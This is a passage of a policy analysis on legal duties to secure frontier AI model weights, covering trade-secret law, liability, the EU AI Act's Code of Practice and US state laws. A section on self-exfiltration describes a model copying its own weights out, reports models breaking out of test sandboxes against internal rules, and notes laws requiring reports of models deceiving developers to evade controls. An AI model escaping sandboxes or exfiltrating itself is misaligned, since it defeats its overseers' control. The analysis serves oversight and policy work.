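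Suppose each of five companies has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, and each theft has a one-in-five chance of becoming public (both figures are invented). Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is about 54%, but the chance that the public hears of none is 0.99 to the power 15, or about 86%. So the public would probably hear of no thefts even if one had probably happened. Having heard of none doesn't show that one has happened, and it does count against thieves often stealing and publishing weights, since people would notice that.

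### What trade-secret law requires

Trade-secret law gives a developer one legal reason to guard its weights. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on access are often enough. A developer at SL2 would probably pass this test without much difficulty.

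Courts don't expect owners to guard against everything. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over du Pont's half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The appeals court held that du Pont didn't have to go to the enormous expense of putting a roof over the site. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Judge Richard Posner explained that precautions take money and slow down work, so whether they are reasonable depends on their costs and benefits.

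That calculation includes only the benefits to the owner. A judge in a trade-secret case asks whether the company did enough to keep its secret from competitors, and has no reason to consider how many strangers a thief could hurt. Mark Lemley has argued that trade-secret law is useful partly because it lets companies spend less on physical secrecy, since they can sue if someone steals from them. This makes sense for a recipe or a customer list, but a lawsuit is a poor substitute for security if a stolen model can kill people.

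The penalty for carelessness is also mild. An owner that fails to take reasonable measures loses its trade-secret claim against the thief, but it can keep running the model and training new ones. No one checks the owner's security beforehand, and people at risk from a theft can't use trade-secret law to demand better protection. The owner can also give up the secret by publishing the weights.

### An upgrade that a developer would decline

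An example with invented figures shows the gap between the developer's interests and everyone else's. A developer can buy a $300 million security upgrade that would reduce the chance of theft over its model's useful life from 5% to 2%. If someone stole the weights, the developer would lose $2 billion and the public would suffer $20 billion of harm. The upgrade would therefore reduce the expected loss by $60 million for the developer and $600 million for the public.

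| Who benefits | Calculation | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 3% × $2 billion | $60 million |
| The public | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million |
| Everyone together | 3% × $22 billion | $660 million |

The upgrade costs $300 million and is worth more than twice that overall, but it would save the developer only $60 million. A developer that considers only its own losses would turn it down.

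The possibility of lawsuits helps a little. Suppose victims have a 20% chance of winning against the developer, and could collect at most $10 billion because it has no more money to pay them:

3% × 20% × $10 billion = $60 million

That brings the developer's total benefit to $120 million, which is still $180 million too little. For better odds alone to close that gap, victims would need an 80% chance of winning.

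The conclusion depends on the size of the public harm, *H*. The upgrade breaks even for society when:

3% × ($2 billion + *H*) = $300 million, so *H* = $8 billion

If a theft would cause less than $8 billion of harm, the developer would be right to decline the upgrade. The harm could fall below that level if an equivalent open-weight model were released soon after the theft. Suppose the $20 billion of harm would build up evenly over a year, but an equivalent model becomes public after four months. The theft would then be responsible for only about $6.7 billion of it, and the upgrade would no longer be worthwhile. Expensive security is therefore easiest to justify for abilities that no other developer is about to publish.

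Competition makes the problem worse. Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. Two developers might each be willing to buy the upgrade if the other did too, but hold back for fear of being the only one. A legal requirement on both would remove that fear.

### Liability or regulation

Governments can encourage safety by making companies pay for the harm they cause, or by setting rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell listed four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

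Shavell thought liability works better than regulation when companies know more than regulators about a risk and the cost of reducing it. AI developers know more about their own computers, staff and software. A regulator that wrote a detailed list of security measures might choose the wrong ones, and the list would quickly go out of date. But governments may know more about foreign intelligence services, which is why Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified warnings with developers. Public bodies such as AISI also test what models can do. Shavell's condition therefore seems to favour liability for decisions about particular measures, and regulation for decisions about which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

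Once a harm exceeds everything a company owns, the threat of a lawsuit has little extra effect. In the example, the developer would treat $20 billion of harm as if it were $10 billion. The largest AI companies could pay for a lot of damage, but probably not for a pandemic, and a start-up with a dangerous model could pay for very little. This is a strong reason to prefer regulation over lawsuits for the worst harms.

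A developer might also escape a lawsuit. Victims may not be able to tell whether an attacker used a stolen model, an open-weight one or no model at all. If a foreign state took the weights unnoticed, nobody would know there was a developer to sue. Even with good evidence, a court might hold only the criminal responsible, although American courts sometimes hold a company liable for a crime it should have foreseen. This condition favours regulation even more clearly, and the 20% chance of success in the example may well be too high.

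Liability usually costs less to run than inspection, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. But very few companies train frontier models, so inspecting perhaps a dozen of them would cost little compared with the harm in the example. The security measures themselves could still be very expensive.

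Shavell recommended using regulation and liability together when neither works well enough alone, and leaked weights seem to be such a case. Regulation could set a minimum, and liability could give developers a reason to go beyond it when they know about a weakness that the regulator has missed.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could also make liability stronger. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Under compulsory insurance, the developer would have to buy enough cover to pay them. Suppose strict liability raises the victims' chance of success from 20% to 50%, and insurance raises the amount they can collect from $10 billion to $20 billion. The developer's total benefit from the upgrade, including the $60 million it saves directly, would be:

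| Rule | Calculation | Total benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $60 million + 3% × 20% × $10 billion | $120 million |
| Strict liability alone | $60 million + 3% × 50% × $10 billion | $210 million |
| Compulsory insurance alone | $60 million + 3% × 20% × $20 billion | $180 million |
| Both | $60 million + 3% × 50% × $20 billion | $360 million |

Only the combination gives the developer enough reason to pay $300 million. If the developer were insured, it would get most of the benefit through a lower premium, so the insurer would have to know how good the developer's security was. The insurer would probably send its own inspectors and refuse to cover a company that ignored them. Insurers would then do much of a regulator's work, perhaps with more expertise and a stronger financial interest in getting it right.

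It is unclear whether anyone would sell that much cover. Insurers have no history of similar losses to base a price on, and one attack could lead to claims in many countries at once. Some seem reluctant to insure AI at all. They have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests. Strict liability also does nothing about thefts that nobody detects or attacks that nobody can trace. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes, as a partial answer, letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same carelessness could have caused a disaster. The developer would then pay something for the risk before the disaster happened. But this only works if there are smaller cases, and a model could go from harmless to catastrophic with nothing in between.

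### Reasons to leave security to developers

The $2 billion loss in the example may be too low. A developer whose best model became free to download could lose customers, investors, its lead over competitors and the trust of governments that buy its services. If it expected a theft to cost it $10 billion, it would buy the upgrade even if no law required it, because 3% of $10 billion is $300 million. Managers may also overestimate the risk of an embarrassing theft and spend more than they need to.

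Some evidence suggests that companies act without a legal duty. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although most commitments in such frameworks are voluntary. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 standard. They took part as individuals and may not support everything in it, but their employers presumably wouldn't have let them help without some interest in better security.

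A developer's wish to avoid its own losses protects the public best when the thief is likely to publish the model or sell it to a competitor. That incentive may be weakest against foreign intelligence services, which are the hardest attackers to stop, because they would keep the weights to themselves. The developer might not lose a single customer, even if such a service used the model to attack hospitals or power stations.

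Regulation can also make security worse. RAND warns that fixed requirements can distract an organisation from its particular needs. For example, a company that has to satisfy a long checklist may neglect a serious weakness that isn't on it. Tight restrictions also slow down useful research, including safety research, and if only one country imposes them, some of the work may move elsewhere. A rule that specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop, but leaves the method to the developer, would avoid some of these problems. Someone would still have to check whether the method worked, and the most thorough audits aren't feasible yet.

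### The US rules for dangerous pathogens

American law already imposes security duties on private organisations because of what a thief could do with their property. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses such pathogens, through the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. That Act is the basis of today's Federal Select Agent Program.

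The government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. For those that threaten people, officials consider how badly each one harms health, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. A laboratory that wants to keep anything on the list must register, write a security plan and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. If a sample disappears, the laboratory must report it immediately. For the most dangerous group, which includes anthrax and Ebola, the laboratory must also assess whether staff are trustworthy, both before they start work and afterwards.

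These duties apply whether or not the laboratory values its samples or wants to keep them secret. A university with a vial of anthrax that nobody has used for 20 years has the same basic duties as a company developing a vaccine. If it neglects them, it can lose its permission to hold the pathogen. In 2007, officials suspended research on such pathogens at Texas A&M University after it failed to report a worker's infection promptly, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

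The rules don't prevent every failure. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an Army scientist with authorised access, which is why the program focuses so much on staff. In 2015, long after the rules had taken effect, the Army discovered that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that staff believed was dead. Scientists have also complained that the paperwork and delays discourage useful research.

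Many of the same duties could apply to model weights. The law could require a developer to register a dangerous model, accept inspections and staff background checks, and report any theft at once. Early reporting would be especially useful because it might come before the weights were circulating, while a court still had some hope of recovering them. It would also make the public record more reliable, at least for thefts that companies detect.

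Deciding which models to cover would be harder. Officials can list anthrax and expect it to be just as dangerous next year, but new models appear every few months. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training, when the weights already need protection. Lawmakers would have to choose a sign of danger they can measure early, such as the computing power used in training, and accept that it will sometimes include harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

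## The duty to secure models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the abandoned US export rule and about 18 times what Meta used to train the largest LLaMA model. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

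### Who has to protect what

A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, and places it on the EU market. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the company can be based anywhere. It also has the duty if it sells the model only as part of another product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it.)

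The Act doesn't define "adequate", but *Recital 115* gives some guidance. It lists events a provider should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and ways around the model's safeguards. It also suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with digital and physical controls that suit the circumstances and the risks.

A provider with poor security violates the AI Act even if nobody steals the model, whereas a careless owner under trade-secret law risks only losing its claim against the thief. Because the Act also ties the duty to systemic risk, the protection it requires depends partly on the potential harm to third parties.

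The duty may not apply to every dangerous model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its most capable model for its own research might therefore argue that it had no duty to secure that model. For models that go on sale, the EU's official guidance is that companies should protect the weights during development too.

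### The attackers a company must plan for

That guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a copy of the part that contains the security commitments.

A company that signs the Code must first write a Security Goal listing the attackers its protections should stop. The list must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The company must consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to be able to do later.

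The Code describes the outside attacker as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure, but no access to the company. RAND describes attackers at SL3 in almost the same terms. The state hackers at SL4 have roughly ten times as many people and as much money, and the Code doesn't explicitly require a company to plan for them. But the developer of a model like Mythos 5 would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect foreign intelligence services to be interested in it.

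An earlier draft of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reportedly required SL3 by name. The final version sets no RAND level and cites RAND's report as an example of guidance with which companies can compare their protections. The change may matter less than it seems, since the final Code kept RAND's description of the attacker. But without a required level, a company can more easily argue that a different set of protections would stop that attacker.

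### The protections on the list

The Code gives a list of objectives and a standard way to achieve each one. A company can use a different method if it achieves the same objective, but has to justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The main protections for unpublished weights are:

- a register of every device and location where the company stores them, and an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage;
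- encryption whenever the weights are in storage or in transit;
- approval for each person and program with access, which the company must check at least every six months;
- limits on how many people have direct access and on how fast a model can send out data;
- restricted entry to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

Waymo had to wait 17 months for a court to order an account of who had held its files. A register gives a developer part of that information from the start. Although a register can't list a thief's copy, it can help the developer work out which machine the thief copied from and who had access to that machine.

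The Code also calls for confidential computing, which RAND adds only at SL4, but qualifies this with "as appropriate". The same words qualify several of the tests a company should run, including attacks by its own testers and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. A company needs independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, which it initially judges for itself. This requirement is much weaker than the confidential audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

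The Code has a separate section on insider threats, which it defines to include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and spies who have joined the company, as well as accidental leaks. Under the Code, companies should run background checks on anyone who might reasonably get access to the weights, train staff to recognise and report threats, and test their integrity from time to time. A background check may miss someone who decides to take the files years after joining, so limits on copying would probably work better against an engineer like Levandowski.

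### A model that copies itself out

The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. A model that can run programs and break into computers might send its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control, an act the Code calls self-exfiltration. To reduce this risk, a developer should run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can access.

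etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission started questioning AI companies after models broke out of their test environments, or sandboxes, including OpenAI models that used websites and communication channels against internal rules. These incidents aren't known to have involved a model copying its weights, and a copy would need hardware powerful enough to run it. But a developer that relies on one sandbox to keep the weights in should probably add a safeguard that doesn't depend on it, such as a physical limit on outgoing data, which would slow down a model just as it would a human thief.

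### When the duty ends

Under the Code, a company has to protect a model's weights until they are public or it has securely deleted them, so it must still guard a retired model kept in an archive. Before publishing the weights, the company is supposed to judge the risks of release acceptable. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that an open licence doesn't automatically free a developer from the Act's duties on systemic risk.

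The final Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As with the exemption in the abandoned US export rule, the reasoning is that guarding a model does little good if a thief can already get a better one for free. Since open-weight models are only about four months behind on average, many closed models could become exempt within a year of release.

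Claude Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than the open-weight GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's hacking tests. On those results, Mythos Preview isn't inferior to GLM-5.3, so Anthropic would still have to protect it, but a slightly better open-weight model could end that duty.

One weakness of the exemption is that it compares capabilities in general, so it might cover a model that is worse than an open-weight one at most things but better at biology. The Code tells signatories to interpret it with systemic risk in mind, so a regulator would probably compare the dangerous abilities separately, but the exemption doesn't explicitly require this.

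The Code's exemption doesn't distinguish between weights published by their developer and leaked weights. Read literally, if a torrent of Mythos 5 appeared, it would end Anthropic's commitment to guard that model and exempt every weaker model made by other developers. Ending the commitment for Mythos 5 makes sense, because better security wouldn't make the weights secret again. But if hosts were still removing the leaked copies, it would be too early for other developers to relax their security. The Commission could reply that the exemption is in the Code and not in Article 55, so a developer that relied on it might still have inadequate security under the Act.

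### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, a year after it took effect. Developers have longer to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes a sequence in which the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model if the information isn't enough, and then require changes. The Commission can also impose fines.

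| Power | Before a leak | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | Can reveal weak security | Can establish what the developer did and when it knew |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Shows what a thief would gain | Shows what is in circulation |
| Require measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | Can make the developer improve its security | Can protect the developer's other models |
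| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Stops people using it, but someone can still steal the stored weights | Stops the official service, but not the leaked copies |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | Punishes poor security even without a theft | Punishes poor security, but retrieves nothing |

Companies that sign the Code also have to describe their Security Goal and protections in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale, so the AI Office can look for weaknesses before a thief finds them. Its power to evaluate a model may not help much with security, because officials with access to the model can learn what it can do but not who could copy its weights. They would have to rely largely on documents for that.

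The European Commission's official text of *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation and copyright, but doesn't mention Article 55. To require better security, the Commission would apparently have to either evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk, or restrict the model. However, Recital 164, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that lawmakers wanted the Commission to be able to use such requests to enforce providers' obligations more generally.

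Fines may partly fill the gap. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

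Whether this is enough depends on how likely a fine is. In the last section's example, a developer would refuse a $300 million security upgrade because it would save the company only $60 million. If the developer's turnover is $10 billion, the largest fine is $300 million, so it would have to expect an 80% chance of paying the maximum for the threat to cover the $240 million difference. With a turnover of $40 billion, a 20% chance would be enough. Unlike someone bringing a lawsuit, the Commission doesn't have to wait for a theft or find a victim.

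The reporting rule can help only after a theft. A company that signs the Code must normally tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. In five days, a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could send 54 copies of a 1-terabyte model. Like a surprise seizure, the deadline is more useful against a thief who wants to keep the model private, but the five days start only when the company learns its model was involved.

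### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests from late August 2026. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Some reports, including Arab 48's, seem to have merged the two sets, which makes it look as if the Commission asked more than 30 companies about security.

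The Commission didn't at first name the recipients of its information requests, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and no fine seems to have followed yet.

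### Whether the duty is strong enough

The word "adequate" is vague. A company can write a modest Security Goal, decide that some protections aren't appropriate for it, and defend both choices if the Commission objects. This vagueness may also make it hard to prove that a company was negligent. But a law that listed exact measures would soon be out of date, and the Code does at least describe an attacker that every signatory must plan for. A more explicit requirement to plan for state hackers would strengthen the duty without telling companies which equipment to buy.

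Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, at least until an official European standard exists. Christoph adds that such a company can expect more requests for information, and names Meta as the most prominent one outside the Code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. Even for them, following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the copy of its text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). Gardhouse and colleagues worry more generally that the Act leaves AI companies too much discretion.

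The Commission may not have enough experts to judge whether a company's security is good or only well described in its reports. When the Code appeared, the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties on systemic risk, which would mean about 7 to 20 staff for each company. That should be plenty if the Commission can hire them. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones. In May 2026, Christoph still described the unit as small.

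The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment. However, experts in testing models don't necessarily know how to defend a data centre against spies.

Giving regulators more access would also give thieves more places to steal from. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May a Commission spokesperson gave no details when asked how officials would secure their access to advanced models. The Act requires officials to keep what they learn confidential, but a thief who broke into the AI Office might find descriptions of several companies' defences in one place. Officials would reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive details at the developer's site.

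Finally, an order to withdraw a model can't remove copies that have leaked. For AI systems, the Act defines "recall" as getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled, which is possible only with users the provider can reach. The Commission could still act against a business that offered a leaked model in Europe. Someone who modifies a model substantially enough can also become its provider under the Act, with the duties and possible fines that brings. But if a person downloads the weights and runs them at home, the Commission has nothing to withdraw, because that person hasn't put a model on the market.

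## US state laws, federal bills and Australia's proposal

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI models, but none of them sets a minimum level of security for model weights. The EU requires "adequate" protection, whereas these states require the largest developers to publish their own security plans and follow them. Developers must also report some thefts of weights, but only after someone has died or been injured.

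### Three laws from one template

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois duties that matter most for security start a year later. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The three laws share most of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them an emerging common model for state regulation. The table uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

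| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a security plan | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Duty concerning weights | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights | Same, but the description must be "in detail" | Same as California |
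| Minimum level of security | None | None | None |
| When a theft of weights is reportable | If it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Deadline for the report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

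A developer can't avoid these laws by moving its offices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

New York and Illinois also make large developers register. The Federal Select Agent Program does the same for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, but those laboratories must also report which pathogens they have. The two state statutes require developers to list their owners, addresses and contacts, but don't specifically require them to say which models they have or where they keep the weights. The state offices that run the registers could add questions about both to the form.

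### Security plans that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. One of the framework's ten required subjects is how the company secures unreleased weights against transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the statute doesn't specify what kind of attacker the company must be able to stop. A developer could apparently satisfy the wording by describing protections that would stop only amateurs, RAND's lowest level, as long as it really had those protections.

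Under SB 53, a large developer must still follow its own framework. Anthropic has said publicly that two people must approve access to its weights. If a large developer put that rule in its framework and then let one engineer copy the weights without a second person's approval, it would violate SB 53 even if nobody stole anything.

However, a company that makes more commitments risks breaking more of them, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to describe its security in general terms and leave out any measure it might fail to maintain. The company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Competitors and customers may notice the change, but they might not see the details, because the company can redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity.

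In SB 53, "unreleased model weights" most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, because the law uses a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers. Anthropic might in theory argue that it released the weights of Claude Mythos 5 by selling it as a hosted model, but this reading seems wrong. A draft bill in Congress avoids the ambiguity by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

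A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year doesn't need a framework. It must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clauses in the California and New York laws, and in the bill the Illinois General Assembly passed, apply only to large developers. A smaller company that hid a reportable theft would break the law but face no penalty under it.

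The penalties are small even for large developers. In the earlier example of the $300 million security upgrade, a $1 million penalty would close less than half a per cent of the developer's $240 million gap, even if the developer were certain to pay it. The developer would owe nothing unless it had promised the upgrade in its framework.

### The duty that California rejected

California's legislature had already passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required security directly. Before training a model, a developer would have had to put in place reasonable protections against unauthorised access and misuse. Those protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from sophisticated attackers such as state hackers. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train.

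Unlike the "reasonable measures" test in trade-secret law, this standard would have made a judge consider what the model could do to other people.

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the requirement covered only the copies they controlled. Its drafters seem to have accepted that no developer can switch off a leaked copy.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. That objection could justify covering more models as easily as covering none. The following year, California passed SB 53, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* presents as its successor. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold but requires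 a published plan in place of SB 1047's direct duty.

New York made a similar change after its legislature approved a stronger text. The original RAISE Act would have required a safety and security protocol that included protections against unauthorised access, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment replaced that version with California's approach. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to Legiplex (2026). It also cut the maximum penalties, originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

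### Thefts that nobody has to report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the same wording as AGORA's version, so the condition isn't a copying error. New York and Illinois have adopted the same wording.

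A court would more likely apply the condition to the whole list than only to exfiltration, the last item. A lawyer who wanted earlier reports could argue for the narrower reading, which would make unauthorised access reportable by itself. But nearly every theft by an outsider starts with unauthorised access, so the condition would then have hardly any effect.

A hypothetical timeline shows how late a report could come. On 1 March, a developer discovers that someone has copied its weights. On 1 April, the thief posts them as a torrent. On 1 July, attackers use the model against a hospital and a patient dies. On 1 August, investigators trace the attack to the stolen model.

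| Rule | Deadline for the report | Compared with the torrent |
|---|---|---|
| California | 16 August | 137 days after |
| New York and Illinois | 4 August | 125 days after |
| A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovering any theft | 4 March | 28 days before |

In those 28 days, police could look for the thief while one person still had all the copies, and a judge could order a seizure. Other developers could check whether they had the same weakness. Software companies could prepare for attacks, as Microsoft did after the NSA warned it about EternalBlue. A rule like SB 53's would not have required the NSA to give that warning.

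If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and used them quietly, the developer might never have to report the theft, because nobody could connect an injury to it.

The laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt, so the deadline gives no warning before the first injury.

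Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it also has a gap. The laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to help shut down a payment system, causing $5 billion in losses but no injuries. If they directed each step themselves, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

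A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. So if no one was injured, a company would probably have to tell the state about a model that tricked it and copied out its own weights, but not about an employee who copied the same weights to a portable drive.

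The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need these reports to intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. The legislature's findings in SB 53 refer to "ongoing and emerging risks". The injury condition works against both aims, at least for stolen weights.

There is a reasonable argument for limiting which incidents developers must report, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer whose permissions nobody updated after a change of team, and an agency that received hundreds of such reports might miss an important one. But lawmakers could exclude trivial cases without waiting for an injury. The original RAISE Act covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release" and escape of weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible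 AI Safety and Education Act*. SB 1047 had a similar rule. A developer could still have underestimated the risk and not reported an incident, but the theft of a model like Mythos 5 would almost certainly have qualified.

States may still get some early warnings. A developer can report a theft voluntarily, and California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew of a hidden theft might well qualify. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines an incident slightly more broadly, to include thefts that cause property damage, but that definition affects which employees are protected and doesn't expand what the company must report.

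New York could go further without a new statute because its AI office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve the law's purpose. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" isn't one of them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Requiring developers to report thefts when they discover them would be an obvious first step.

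### Proposals in Washington and Canberra

Congress hasn't passed a law that requires developers to secure their weights, but some members have proposed rules that would come closer to doing so than state laws do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's rules for frontier models are its most important part for many developers.

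Under the draft, a large developer's framework would have to cover the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights, according to Roll Call. The state laws are similar, but the draft's enforcement is much stronger. An independent organisation with a federal licence would check twice a year whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. If regulators treated the missing upgrade in the upgrade example as a continuing violation, the developer would owe $240 million after 240 days at that rate. That would be enough to close the gap in the example if the developer expected regulators to act.

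Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House AI bill, apparently the same draft, would also have the Government Accountability Office audit the measures that protect model weights. The audit could give Congress its first independent assessment of the companies' security.

In July, Trahan's office published the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines risk mitigation as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike Judge Posner's test for trade secrets, this test would count the danger to the public. A duty to reach this level of mitigation could include protecting the weights, since a thief might use them to cause a catastrophe. However, a developer could justify a considerable risk by claiming that a model has enormous benefits.

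The bill may also fix the reporting problem. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, interprets it as requiring developers to report unauthorised access to weights even if no harm results. If Congress passes it in that form, the developer in the example would have to report the theft in March rather than August.

Other federal measures would do less to protect weights. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes a bill to identify AI risks and improve coordination between government and industry, and its summary doesn't mention a duty to protect weights. Some September reports also referred to an American AI Security Act, but it is unclear whether that is a separate bill.

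On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who looked at security could find weaknesses before a thief did. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore the auditor's advice without breaking the law.

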